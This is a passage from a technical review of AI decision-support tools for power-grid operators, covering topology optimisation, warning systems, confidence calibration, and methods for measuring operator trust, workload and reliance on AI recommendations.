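Another method is to penalise distance from the usual layout. On their second grid, Westerbeck and colleagues found a plan with two splits and two disconnections that left 905 megawatts of overload, and one with only two disconnections that left 918. If each split or disconnection carries a penalty of *w* megawatts, the plans score 905 + 4*w* and 918 + 2*w*, so the simpler plan has the lower score once *w* exceeds 6.5. The researchers expect operators to prefer it too, because the 13-megawatt difference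 is barely larger than a typical forecast error. Their program keeps the best plan for each amount of switching and lets people choose among them, instead of fixing a penalty.

The 2023 design has a setting that runs from 0 (only redispatch) to 1 (only switching). Fuxjäger and colleagues tested five values on 246 simulated days with congestion. Congestion is given as a percentage of what would occur with no action, switching as a percentage of the amount in switching-only plans, and redispatch as a percentage of the amount in redispatch-only plans.

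| Setting | Congestion left | Switching | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.8% | 95.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

The middle setting avoids about four fifths of the redispatch with just over half the switching. Most of the change happens between 0.25 and 0.5, so an operator who moved the setting slightly could get a very different plan.

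In behaviour cloning, an agent learns to reproduce an expert's choices from examples of grid states and the actions taken in them. The expert is often another program. *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes a training scheme that starts with a simple search program, continues with behaviour cloning and ends with reinforcement learning. An agent that copies a search program may learn faster, but its proposals will not look any more familiar to operators. Copying operators would seem the most direct way to make an agent act like one, but it would require records of their decisions in difficult cases, and the agent would also learn their habit of leaving good options unused.

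*Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype interface that lets experts steer an optimisation program with feedback. An expert who objects to a substation layout could rule it out without having to show which layout is right.

Researchers can also train an agent and then fit a decision tree to its choices. Dmitruka and Freivalds collected grid states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit and trained a tree with 100 end points to predict the agent's choices in them. The tree's choice matched the agent's first choice in 78.3% of test states and was among the agent's top three in 99.9%. They then let the agent and the tree each control the simulated grid in 100 episodes of up to three weeks.

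| Controller | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|
| No action | 3 |
| Original agent | 37 |
| Decision tree | 59 |
| Random forest of 100 trees | 59 |

The tree probably did better than the agent it learned from because that agent was only partly trained and still chose actions somewhat at random. A better-trained agent might do as well as the tree. In one episode, the tree survived but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, which an operator would be unlikely to accept as a success.

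The tree's first tests check which busbar certain equipment is on. Dmitruka and Freivalds argue that operators think about switching in these terms, but they did not ask any operators. The original agent relied mainly on line loadings, so the tree reaches similar choices for different reasons. The tree can truthfully explain only the recommendations it makes itself. With a depth of 18, it is also much larger than the short rules operators could memorise.

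### Trials with TSO staff in 2025 and 2026

Recent trials at TSOs have mostly involved optimisation programs, which search afresh for each case, rather than trained agents. The GridOptions user study tested one such program, and operational planners at two European TSOs are evaluating another, the Elia program. These planners prepare for the next day rather than run the grid in real time. In Germany, they spend about 45 minutes looking for topology actions by hand, and in Belgium they aim for less than 30. The program therefore has to finish within 15 minutes to leave time for review. On one grid, only 16.9% of the plans from its fast search passed the check with the full power-flow equations, so planners would have wasted most of their time on an unchecked list. Westerbeck and colleagues do not report the planners' decisions.

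*Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) reports a test on 71 past days of data from German TSOs, in which adding topology actions reduced simulated redispatch by about 7%. This is far below the 60% cost saving on the competition grid, although the methods, grids and measures all differ. Fuxjäger and colleagues had expected smaller savings in practice, partly because operators would avoid switching that achieved little. Even the 7% may be too high, because the calculation may have omitted constraints that operators must respect. The study recommends keeping a person in the process after the optimisation.

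Trained agents are at an earlier stage. AI4REALNET (2026) planned to combine its components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026, and Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* lists reinforcement-learning agents among AINETUS's components. In September 2026, a talk at an LF Energy (2026) conference presented agents that propose switching after a contingency, using a detailed model of substation switches on a test grid. The Austrian funding agency FFG (2026) describes an interface that shows the alternatives and their effects but leaves the decision to people, and calls it a research prototype that is not ready for a control room. None of these projects appears to have published what operators decided when an agent proposed an unfamiliar action.

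Britain's system operator, NESO, compared topology optimisation tools and found that a handful of transmission system operators were in the early stages of using machine learning. It judged the tools' interfaces underdeveloped for control rooms and found that the tools were not connected to the systems operators use to monitor and control the grid. An operator using such a tool would have to copy each proposed switching action from one screen to another by hand.

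## Telling operators when the tool may be wrong

An operator can't fully check every unfamiliar switching action, so it helps to know which ones are most likely to be bad. A tool can attach a confidence score to each recommendation or show a warning only when its confidence is low. Both methods depend on how well the score matches the tool's actual performance.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. For example, about 80% of the recommendations scored 80% should be right. The invented figures below compare two tools that each made 1,000 recommendations.

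| Confidence shown | Recommendations | Right, tool A | Right, tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 48 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 195 |
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 510 |

Tool A is calibrated and tool B is overconfident. When tool B shows 95% confidence, an operator expects one bad recommendation in 20, but three in 20 are bad.

A calibrated score may not help the operator choose which recommendations to check. Tool A is right 870 times out of 1,000, so a display that showed 87% beside every recommendation would also be calibrated, but it would not show which ones were more likely to be wrong.

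Establishing calibration also takes many cases. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives 20 cases a score of 80% each, it could easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 of them right, so a TSO cannot judge the score from a handful of emergencies. A tool may be calibrated over a whole year but overconfident during storms, because the many quiet days dominate the average.

### High confidence on an unfamiliar grid

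Suppose a model learns to predict from the flow on one line whether the grid is secure. In training, the flow ranged from 600 to 1,000 megawatts, and states above 800 were mostly insecure. The model calculates its confidence that the grid is secure as

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((flow − 800)/40))

This gives 50% at 800 megawatts, 88% at 720 and 99.3% at 600. Now an operator splits a substation, which pushes power onto a weaker line nearby and reduces the flow on the first line to 300 megawatts. The formula gives 99.9996%, which is higher than its confidence for any training case, although the training data included no grid like this one and the weaker line may be close to its limit. The model's confidence depends on the distance from the 800-megawatt boundary, and an unfamiliar state can be far from that boundary.

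Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data on similar cases, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation that more data would not remove, such as gusts of wind. The formula reflects only the overlap between secure and insecure cases near 800 megawatts, so it leaves out epistemic uncertainty. A separate check could flag any flow outside the training range, but with hundreds of inputs, it could miss a new combination of values that are each within range.

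Good average results can also hide specific weaknesses. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a test in which a program disturbed the inputs of a grid-control agent on a simulated 14-bus grid. With random disturbances at a 20% setting, the agent kept the grid running for about 95% as long as it did without them. When the program had learned what to disturb, all three measures of the agent's performance fell below 30%. The test did not cover confidence scores, but a score calibrated on the random disturbances would probably have been far too high for the learned ones.

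### The 2021 competition and its attention budget

The 2021 edition of the Learning to Run a Power Network competition required agents to warn of their own failures. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) explain that they wanted to avoid overloading operators with too many warnings. They also wanted to avoid giving operators none, because an operator who gets no warnings may stop following events and then have to take over without knowing what is wrong or where.

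The competition attracted 100 participants. Their agents ran a simulated grid, a third of a 118-bus test system, through 24 week-long scenarios. An opponent program disconnected one line at a time, about once a day, for two to eight hours. When an agent had low confidence in its actions, it was supposed to send a warning naming one of three areas of the grid.

Each warning used one unit of an attention budget, which represented the operator's limited attention. The budget held at most 3 units and refilled at 1.5 units a day, so it took 16 hours to replace the unit used by one warning. An agent with a full budget could send three warnings in a row, but the budget then took two days to refill.

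The warning score for each scenario followed these rules:

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| No blackout | 100 |
| Blackout, with a warning 10 to 60 minutes before | Up to 100 for the right area, up to 67 for the wrong one |
| Blackout, without such a warning | −200 |

The best time to warn was 35 minutes before the blackout, which Marot and colleagues considered long enough for an operator to study the problem. They gave the points for a valid warning as

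points = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of notice| ÷ 25) × area factor

where the area factor is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one. This score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%.

| | Xd_silly (first) | SupremaciaChina (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
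| Warnings per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Time with less than one unit left | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner searched up to four steps ahead and warned only if it found no sequence of actions that would clear an overload. The runner-up combined fixed rules with a learned estimate of whether a warning was appropriate, and it used up its budget faster. In six of the seven blackouts without a valid warning, the agent's best-timed warning came only 10 minutes ahead, and in the seventh it came 75 minutes ahead. Marot and colleagues concede that some well-timed warnings were partly luck, because the agent would probably have sent another if it had not run out of budget.

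The agents were worse at naming the area. The published scores do not fit the formula, but all nine fit a version that squares the timing term. For example, a warning 40 minutes ahead in the wrong area should earn about 54 points by the formula, but its published score is 64, which is 100 × (1 − (5/25)²) × 2/3. If the squared version was used, only one of the nine best warnings named the right area, while guessing among three areas would get about three right. Nine warnings are too few to show that the agents did worse than chance, but an operator could hardly have relied on them to know where to look.

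Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough. No operator took part, and the competition's model of an operator was very simple. A real operator's attention does not recover at a fixed rate, and a warning takes up less of it during a quiet night than in the middle of a restoration. The results therefore show how well agents can time warnings under the competition's rules, but not whether the warnings would help an operator or affect trust.

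A follow-up experiment showed why a warning rule that works well for one agent may work poorly for another. The researchers first used a simple rule that sent a warning when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. They then also simulated the line outages that the opponent might cause next. No agent completed any of the 24 test scenarios.

| Agent | Valid warnings, simple rule | Valid warnings, with simulation |
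|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Chooses actions by simulation | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

An overload is a good sign of trouble if nobody acts on it. But an active agent can clear some overloads itself, so the rule wasted part of its budget on problems the agent went on to solve.

### Learning to predict an agent's failure

Marot and colleagues suggested having the tool learn when to warn instead of writing rules for it. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, which AI4REALNET partly funded. They ran three agents through 1,662 simulated weeks, ten times each, and collected almost 40,000 failures. One agent took no action and the other two switched equipment at substations.

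The researchers then trained models to sort grid states into four classes: the grid survives, or it fails in 25, 15 or 5 minutes. The best model chose the right class in 82% of test cases and distinguished survival from failure in 87%. It also reached 87% on a separate set of scenarios.

The model's predictions were weakest when an operator would have had the most time to act. Twenty-five minutes before a failure, its average predicted probability of survival was 38%. Some failures also left little time for a warning. In about one case in ten, the opponent cut a particular line and the grid collapsed in less than 15 minutes.

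In the largest group of failures for both switching agents, many substations were no longer in their starting layout. This group made up 61% of one agent's failures and 58% of the other's, but only 10% of those of the agent that took no action. The switching may not have caused the collapses, because these runs also lasted the longest. Still, the difference suggests that operators may most need a warning after the tool's own advice has taken the grid into an unfamiliar state.

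### Why most warnings may be false

Even an accurate warning system produces mostly false warnings if poor recommendations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recommendations are poor, and the system flags 90% of these but also 5% of the good ones. It would then give 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor recommendation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good recommendation | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
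| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 warnings, 90 (about 15%) are true. The warnings are still informative, because a marked recommendation is 15 times as likely to be poor as an average one, and an unmarked one has only about a 0.1% chance of being poor. But an operator who finds nothing wrong five times out of six may stop checking the marked recommendations, and the warnings would then have no effect.

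If the 10,000 recommendations cover a year, the operator gets 1.6 warnings a day, close to the competition's allowance of 1.5. At five minutes each, the checks would take 49 hours a year, or about 32 minutes for each poor recommendation found. That could be worthwhile for catching an error that might overload a line. The bigger problem is that low-confidence cases probably cluster during storms, when an operator may already face many alarms. A warning attached to a recommendation the operator is already reading is less disruptive than another entry in the alarm list.

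Raising the threshold for a warning reduces false warnings but lets more poor recommendations through unmarked. If the system marked only 1% of good recommendations and caught 80% of poor ones, 45% of its 179 warnings would be correct, but 20 poor recommendations would reach the operator unmarked instead of 10.

The same arithmetic makes the 87% accuracy that Lehna and colleagues report less impressive, because half of their test cases were failures. If only 1% of cases were failures and the model were 87% accurate on both failures and survivals, about 6% of its warnings would be correct. The real share might be higher, because the researchers chose surviving states with heavily loaded lines, and states with lighter loads should be easier to classify.

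The competition's agents may have had a similar problem. Judging by their warning rates and the length of their runs, the winner sent roughly 83 warnings and gave valid notice of five blackouts, while the runner-up sent about 106 and gave valid notice of four. Some of the other warnings may have been reasonable, since an agent can be in real danger and still save the grid. But false warnings had no penalty beyond using up the budget, because a scenario without a blackout earned 100 points however many warnings the agent sent.

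### An expert's confidence in a classifier

Event detection on real grids also produces output that operators do not need. *Event Screening Methods for the Eastern Interconnection Situational Awareness and Monitoring System* (2022), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports that in tests of a monitoring system for the eastern North American grid, detected events needed further screening before they went to operators. The laboratory later used the system's machine-learning classifier to test whether an expert could improve on a model's own confidence score.

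In that pilot, Fallon, Yin and Anderson (*Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores*, 2022) used a classifier that decides from one minute of measurements whether a generator has tripped or something less important has happened. They reported 85% accuracy, but their count of 36 errors in 207 events implies 83%. They selected 124 of the events, deliberately including 28 that the classifier got wrong, so it was right on only 77% of the selection.

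The pilot had one expert, a power-systems specialist who had trained operators. He first studied 62 events, knowing which ones the classifier had got wrong, and sorted them into groups on a digital whiteboard. He noticed that false reports of generator trips often coincided with spikes, distortion or a bump in the middle of the curve.

He then spent three hours estimating the probability that the classifier would be right about each of the other 62 events, without seeing the answers. He started at 90% for generator trips and 70% for other events, then adjusted for the features he had noticed. For example, he gave 60% to an event with a large spike because the classifier had been right about three of five similar events. An operator could easily understand that reason, but three out of five is weak evidence, compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%.

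Fallon and colleagues tested how well each score predicted whether the classifier was right. They also tested the project's lead researcher, a novice with no power-grid expertise. The p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if the score were unrelated to the classifier's accuracy.

| Score | p-value |
|---|---|
| Classifier's own | 0.002 |
| Expert's | 0.29 |
| Average of classifier's and expert's | below 0.001 |
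| Novice's | 0.55 |
| Average of classifier's and novice's | 0.002 |

The expert's score did not predict the classifier's errors by itself. If anything, the classifier made slightly more errors where he was more confident. Surprisingly, averaging his score with the classifier's gave a smaller p-value than the classifier's score alone, though that does not show how many more errors an operator would catch. Fallon and colleagues planned to investigate this result. They concluded that the sorting exercise had not taught the expert where the classifier fails, and proposed adding practice rounds with feedback.

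PNNL later described the work much more favourably in *Want Better AI?* (2023), a news release about a conference presentation. According to the release, the confidence score was twice as accurate "in some analyses" when a person provided it. The release describes the same number of events and the same 85% reliability, but gives neither the number of experts nor the figures behind the doubling. The pilot, whose result depends on one person, is the better guide until those figures support the stronger claim.

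PNNL intends to extend the expert's scores to similar events and show them to operators with a short explanation. Neither the pilot nor the release reports a test of whether this changes what operators do.

### AI4REALNET's work on uncertainty

The European project is developing methods that estimate uncertainty without an expert. CORDIS names two, conformal prediction and evidential networks, as part of the project's research on epistemic uncertainty.

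Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around a new prediction. Suppose a model predicts the flow on a line after a switching action, and engineers have 99 past cases that they did not use for training. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, say 14 megawatts. If the model now predicts 215 megawatts, the tool displays a range of 201 to 229, and the operator can see that the flow might exceed a limit of 225. Over many predictions, at least 90% of such ranges should contain the true value, even if the model is poor, because larger past errors produce wider ranges. But this holds only if new cases resemble the past ones. If none of the 99 cases had the present substation layout, the ranges may contain the true value less than 90% of the time.

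An evidential network outputs a prediction and an estimate of its own uncertainty. *Prediction of wind turbines power with physics-informed neural networks* (2023) uses one to predict how much power wind turbines produce. The network outputs four numbers, of which γ is the prediction and ν, α and β describe the uncertainty around it.

epistemic variance = β ÷ (ν(α − 1))

ν roughly represents the number of similar cases behind the prediction. In an invented example with β = 200 and α = 3, a ν of 4 gives a standard deviation of 5 megawatts (a variance of 25), and a ν of 0.25 gives 20 megawatts (a variance of 400). Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises high evidence for wrong ones. But the network learns ν from the same data as the prediction, so it can still produce a high ν for a grid state unlike any in that data.

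CORDIS describes advances in both methods up to September 2025 but gives no numerical results, so it is unclear how well either works on a grid. *AINETUS*, Bessa's slides for LF Energy, lists failure prediction and uncertainty modelling among the assistant's "alarm functions" and gives March 2027 as the last planned release date. A TSO has to choose a threshold to turn an uncertainty estimate into an alarm, and it would need to count the false alarms that threshold produces on its own grid data before sending alarms to operators.

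## Measuring trust, workload and reliance

A TSO can count a tool's false alarms without involving operators, but researchers have to study operators to learn whether they would act on the true alarms. In 2020, Marot and colleagues found no standard protocol for testing assistants for grid operators and suggested borrowing step-by-step tests of increasing difficulty from other fields. PNNL tested the ACAT recommender with one power-systems expert, and TenneT studied GridOptions with eight senior operators. Both studies combined questionnaires with records of what participants did on screen.

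### Three questionnaires

Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire (2000) divides trust in a computer system into five parts. Three are a person's judgements of whether the system is reliable, whether it is technically competent and whether they understand it. The other two are emotional: faith that the system will perform well in untested situations, and personal attachment, meaning a strong preference for working with it. In the version that *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage* describes, people rate their agreement with statements about each part from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). PNNL's researchers reworded the statements to name ACAT and wrote a second version about the written procedures, which gave them a baseline for the ACAT ratings. A rating of 2.5 for ACAT suggests a larger gap in trust if the person rates the procedures 4.5 than if they rate them 3.

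Separate averages for the five parts are more useful than a single total. An operator who rates a tool 4 for competence and 1 for understanding may need a better explanation, while one who rates it 1 for competence and 4 for understanding knows how it works and thinks it works badly, but both average 2.5. Even one part can mix different things. PNNL's participant gave lower ratings to a statement about understanding how ACAT would help with decisions than to three others about understanding and using it.

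The questionnaire measures how reliable operators think the tool is, which may differ from its actual record. An operator who has seen ten good recommendations and no bad ones can give the tool the highest rating even if it fails in every storm.

Scores from different studies may not be comparable either. Viebahn and colleagues also started from Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire but wrote their own questions, so TenneT's trust score of 69.2 out of 100 can't be compared with PNNL's ratings. The score also depends on how the researchers converted ratings to a scale of 100. On a five-point scale, 69.2 would mean an average rating of 3.77 if a rating of 1 counted as zero, but 3.46 if the researchers multiplied the average by 20.

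NASA-TLX measures workload. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own effort, frustration and performance. In the original version, they also weight the six ratings by choosing the more important factor in each pair, but many researchers just average the ratings. Suppose an operator uses a scale from 0 to 5 and gives mental demand, time pressure and effort 2 each, frustration 1, physical demand 0, and their own performance the top mark of 5. Good performance counts as low workload, so the researcher must convert that 5 to 0. The average is then 7/6 on the 5-point scale, or 23 out of 100. Without the conversion, it would be 12/6, or 40 out of 100.

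*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage* cites research in which NASA-TLX scores had correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 with other workload questionnaires. These correlations give only limited support for NASA-TLX because all the questionnaires rely on self-report. A single rating at the end also blends ten quiet minutes with two frantic ones. Checking takes effort, so an operator who accepts a proposal unread will probably report less work than one who tests it. A fall in reported workload could therefore be a sign of automation bias.

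The System Usability Scale has ten statements, five positive and five negative, which people rate from 1 to 5. A positive statement contributes the rating minus 1, and a negative statement contributes 5 minus the rating. The researcher adds the ten contributions and multiplies the sum by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. An operator who gives every positive statement 4 and every negative one 2 scores 10 × 3 × 2.5 = 75. Someone who rates every statement 5 without reading them scores 50, which is one reason the scale mixes positive and negative statements.

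Since each person's score is a multiple of 2.5, readers can check published averages. The three TenneT operators averaged 91.7, so their scores must add up to 275. The most tightly grouped scores with that total are 92.5, 92.5 and 90, which have a standard deviation of about 1.2, more than the published 0.5. The published figure would fit if the researchers calculated it before multiplying by 2.5, so using it as a baseline calls for caution. The scale's larger limitation is that none of its ten statements is about whether the tool's output is right.

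### Questions during a simulation

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening on the grid and what will happen next. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, describes how PNNL assessed it while training operators from four utilities in its replica control room. From time to time during a simulation, a trainer asked questions at three levels: perception, such as which key events had occurred; comprehension, such as the state of the grid and which problems were most urgent; and projection, such as how the settings of an automatic protection scheme would change as the day went on. The trainer rated the answers from 1 (incomplete awareness) to 5 (complete awareness).

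These ratings depend on one person's judgement, and a question can alert an operator to something they had overlooked, which changes the behaviour under study. Fallon also found that the three levels missed much of the operators' thinking. Operators focused on action and talked about operating limits, their plans and what could upset those plans. An operator might therefore describe the grid perfectly and still choose a poor remedy.

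A decision-support tool also makes an operator's awareness harder to measure, because the operator's picture of the grid may come from the tool. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) had people decide whether to execute or abort a proposed trajectory. It measured shared awareness by the agreement between a participant's and the AI's judgements of the conditions, and described this measure as crude. If the AI has misread the conditions, a participant who makes the same mistake gets a high score. For grid operators, comparing their answers with the simulated grid's true state would be safer.

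### Workload from the heartbeat

Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to fall as mental load increases. PNNL's participant wore a chest sensor that recorded it without interrupting him. Heart rate itself is a less dependable sign, since some studies found that it rose with mental load and others found that it fell.

Researchers can summarise the variation in several ways. SDNN is the standard deviation of the intervals between beats. RMSSD is the square root of the average squared difference between one interval and the next. The invented recordings below contain the same five intervals in different orders.

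| Intervals (milliseconds) | SDNN | RMSSD |
|---|---|---|
| 800, 840, 790, 850, 820 | 25.5 | 46.4 |
| 790, 800, 820, 840, 850 | 25.5 | 15.8 |

Workload looks the same in both by SDNN, but much higher in the second by RMSSD. A third measure, the LF/HF ratio, compares slow variation with fast variation, and PNNL's researchers interpreted a high ratio as a sign of high workload. The measures can still disagree in real recordings, which have hundreds of beats.

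*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage* reports that heart-based measures of workload in the ACAT trial agreed with one another in four of the six scenarios with enough data. In one of those four, they all indicated more work without the tool, while the participant's NASA-TLX ratings indicated more work with it. Neither is clearly an accurate measure of workload, because people may forget or play down effort, and the heart also responds to movement, speech and breathing, all of which vary when an operator is on the telephone.

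This uncertainty matters more if software acts on the measurement. AI4REALNET is developing a module that estimates an operator's cognitive performance and stress from an electrocardiogram, using a model fitted to each person. The module is meant to help set the system's level of autonomy without input from the operator, which the project team believes could increase trust. Before using the module, a TSO would need to know how often it would wrongly classify a heated telephone call as overload, because the operator could lose some control over decisions when they were most engaged in them.

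### Deciding twice

None of these instruments measures reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. They report recent evidence that trust scores do not show whether people rely on such advice appropriately. For example, an operator may trust a tool highly just because it usually agrees with them.

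A log of accepted recommendations can't show whether an operator who accepted a good one would have done the same thing without it. Researchers therefore need to record the operator's decision before showing the recommendation. In a two-stage test, the operator studies the problem and decides, sees the recommendation, and then decides again. Some of the recommendations are wrong, and the researchers know which. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) used this knowledge to separate the AI's helpful influence from its harmful influence.

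Suppose an operator works through 100 cases.

| First decision | Recommendation | Cases | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 corrected, 8 still wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 kept, 3 abandoned for the wrong answer |
| Right | Right, and the same | 65 | All kept |
| Wrong | Wrong, and the same | 5 | All kept |

The operator accepted help in 12 of the 20 cases where they needed it, or 60%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls this figure relative AI-reliance. The operator resisted bad advice in 7 of 10 cases, or 70%, which is their relative self-reliance. The eight cases where they didn't accept the help they needed are under-reliance, and the three where they followed bad advice are over-reliance. The other 70 cases can't be used for either figure because the operator and the tool already agreed.

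Many studies report only overall agreement, which *Who Should I Trust* (2023) defines as the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation, right or wrong. The next table adds two other operators who faced the same 100 cases and made the same first decisions.

| Operator | Corrected own errors | Resisted wrong advice | Agreed with tool | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 85 | 84 |
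| B | 15 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 85 | 90 |
| C | 5 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 85 | 70 |

All three agreed with the tool 85% of the time. B used it well, while C ignored most of its good advice and accepted all of its bad advice. The first decisions were right in 75 cases, so the tool made C's decisions worse. The tool alone was right in 85 cases, so even A would have done slightly better by accepting all of its advice.

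*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes comparisons of this kind, with the person alone and the AI alone as baselines. Its upper benchmark is the best result anyone could achieve by combining the information in both judgements. In the example, a person who always knew which judgement to believe would be right in 95 cases, but the available information may not make that possible.

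The test needs some changes for a control room. Operators can often clear an overload in several ways, so researchers should use a simulator to check whether each decision clears the overload in time without causing another violation. Operators may also improve a decision just by reconsidering it, so researchers could include cases in which the operator decides again without having seen a recommendation.

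Choosing how many wrong recommendations to include in a study is harder. If a tool is right in 95% of cases, researchers need about 200 cases to get 10 wrong recommendations, and the operator's first decision will be right in only some of those 10. Deliberately adding errors saves time, but operators who notice them will become warier than they would be on shift.

Asking operators for a first decision also makes them do the checking that automation bias leads people to skip, so the test may underestimate over-reliance on a tool that shows its answer at once. Researchers could look for this by showing the recommendation immediately in some cases and comparing how often operators end up with the wrong answer.

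### Comparing an operator's steps with an ideal sequence

Two operators can reach the same decision after different amounts of checking. PNNL plans to track this checking in its training simulations by logging which displays an operator opens, and in what order, after an event such as a generator trip. Fallon compares the observed steps with an ideal sequence. Steps that appear in both are true positives (TP), extra steps are false positives (FP) and missing steps are false negatives (FN).

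content accuracy = TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN)

order accuracy = L ÷ K

K is the number of steps the two sequences share, and L is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both, even if other steps come in between.

Suppose the ideal sequence after a generator trip is the alarm summary, the grid diagram, the generation display and the contingency results. An operator opens the alarm summary, the generation display, the grid diagram and the weather forecast. Three steps match, one is extra and one is missing, so the content accuracy is 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 1) = 60%. The operator opened the generation display before the grid diagram, so only the alarm summary and one of those two count as being in the right order. The order accuracy is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%.

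Both scores depend on a good ideal sequence, but experienced operators may have several sound ways to investigate the same event. In a test of a decision-support tool, the false positives could be seriously misleading. If the ideal sequence doesn't include opening a separate study program to check a recommendation, an operator who does so gets a false positive and scores lower than a colleague who accepted the recommendation unchecked. The log also records only that a display was open, not whether the operator read it or what they saw on the control-room wall without opening anything.

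### AI4REALNET's evaluation protocol

AI4REALNET has the most ambitious plan for combining such measures. Its protocol contains 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, and *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the evaluation into two validation campaigns. CORDIS describes three parts: technical performance and scalability, robustness and safety, and the best balance between AI and people. According to CORDIS, the project has six use cases across electricity, railways and air traffic, an average of two scenarios each, so grid operators would take part in only some of the scenarios.

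The human measures cover trust, workload, usability and user experience, which the partners plan to assess through InteractiveAI, the project's operator interface. Questionnaires can cover these four in an afternoon. According to CORDIS, the measures also include collaboration, autonomy, co-learning (how people and AI learn from each other) and long-term effects. Co-learning requires at least two measurements, one before people use the tool and one after. Long-term effects, such as the loss of skill that Marot and colleagues fear, might not appear until years after the project ends.

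The protocol also includes programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well the AI copes. If the partners ran these while an operator was using the tool, the AI might make the wrong recommendations that a two-stage test needs. But CORDIS's summary doesn't list reliance among the human measures, and a tool could do well on trust, workload and usability even if operators made errors by following it. The summary covers the period to September 2025 and reports no results from operators.

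### What a few operators can show

At TenneT, none of the eight senior operators failed a task with GridOptions. That doesn't mean that the risk of failure is zero. If every operator in a large group has the same probability *p* of failing, the probability that eight of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)⁸. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

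Even if 31% of similar operators would fail, a test of eight would have a 5% chance of seeing no failures. With three operators, the same would be true of a 63% failure rate. To rule out failure rates above 5% with the same confidence, researchers would need to test 59 operators and see no failures.

Because the eight operators were TenneT's whole user group, the bound is needed only to predict how new users or operators at another TSO would do, and it applies only if they resemble the eight. It is based on the eight operators rather than their 88 successful tasks (11 each) because the tasks were not independent. Someone who misunderstands one screen may fail every task that uses it. Counting tasks would have lowered the bound to 3.3%.

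Detecting the effect of a new display takes many more people. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an experiment on advising students about courses, needed 158 participants in six groups for an 80% chance of detecting what researchers usually call a medium-sized effect. It put different people in each group so that experience in one condition would not affect their trust in another. With only eight operators, some of the six groups would have just one person.

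A TSO can get more from a small group by having every operator work both with and without the tool, which also removes differences between people from the comparison. The extra decisions are worth less than their number suggests, though. If *n* operators each make *m* decisions and the correlation between one person's decisions is *r*, the data are worth roughly

nm ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent decisions. For eight operators with 30 decisions each and a correlation of 0.2, that is 240 ÷ 6.8, or about 35. The small number also affects the two reliance figures. Keeping 7 right answers out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

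Repeated trials also let people learn the answers. PNNL's participant worked through each of seven scenarios with and without ACAT, but never the same scenario twice in one day. He also repeated three scenarios without the tool and finished them 59% to 68% faster the second time. When one of those three came up again with ACAT, he solved it from memory. If the researchers had compared only his first run without the tool to his last run with it, they could have credited ACAT with time he saved by remembering.

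The usual precaution is to have half the operators start with the tool and half without it, and to use different scenarios of equal difficulty. A study with only one participant cannot split the starting order this way. A wrong recommendation early in the session can also lower trust in all later ones, so its position should vary between operators.

Using an invented grid makes it less likely that operators already know the answers, but it also prevents them from using much of their expertise. PNNL's participant had never seen the 118-bus test grid before the experiment, and said he was unfamiliar with its procedures and lacked experience of ACAT's reliability. Testing on a TSO's own grid gives a better picture of how operators really decide, provided the scenarios are not events they remember.

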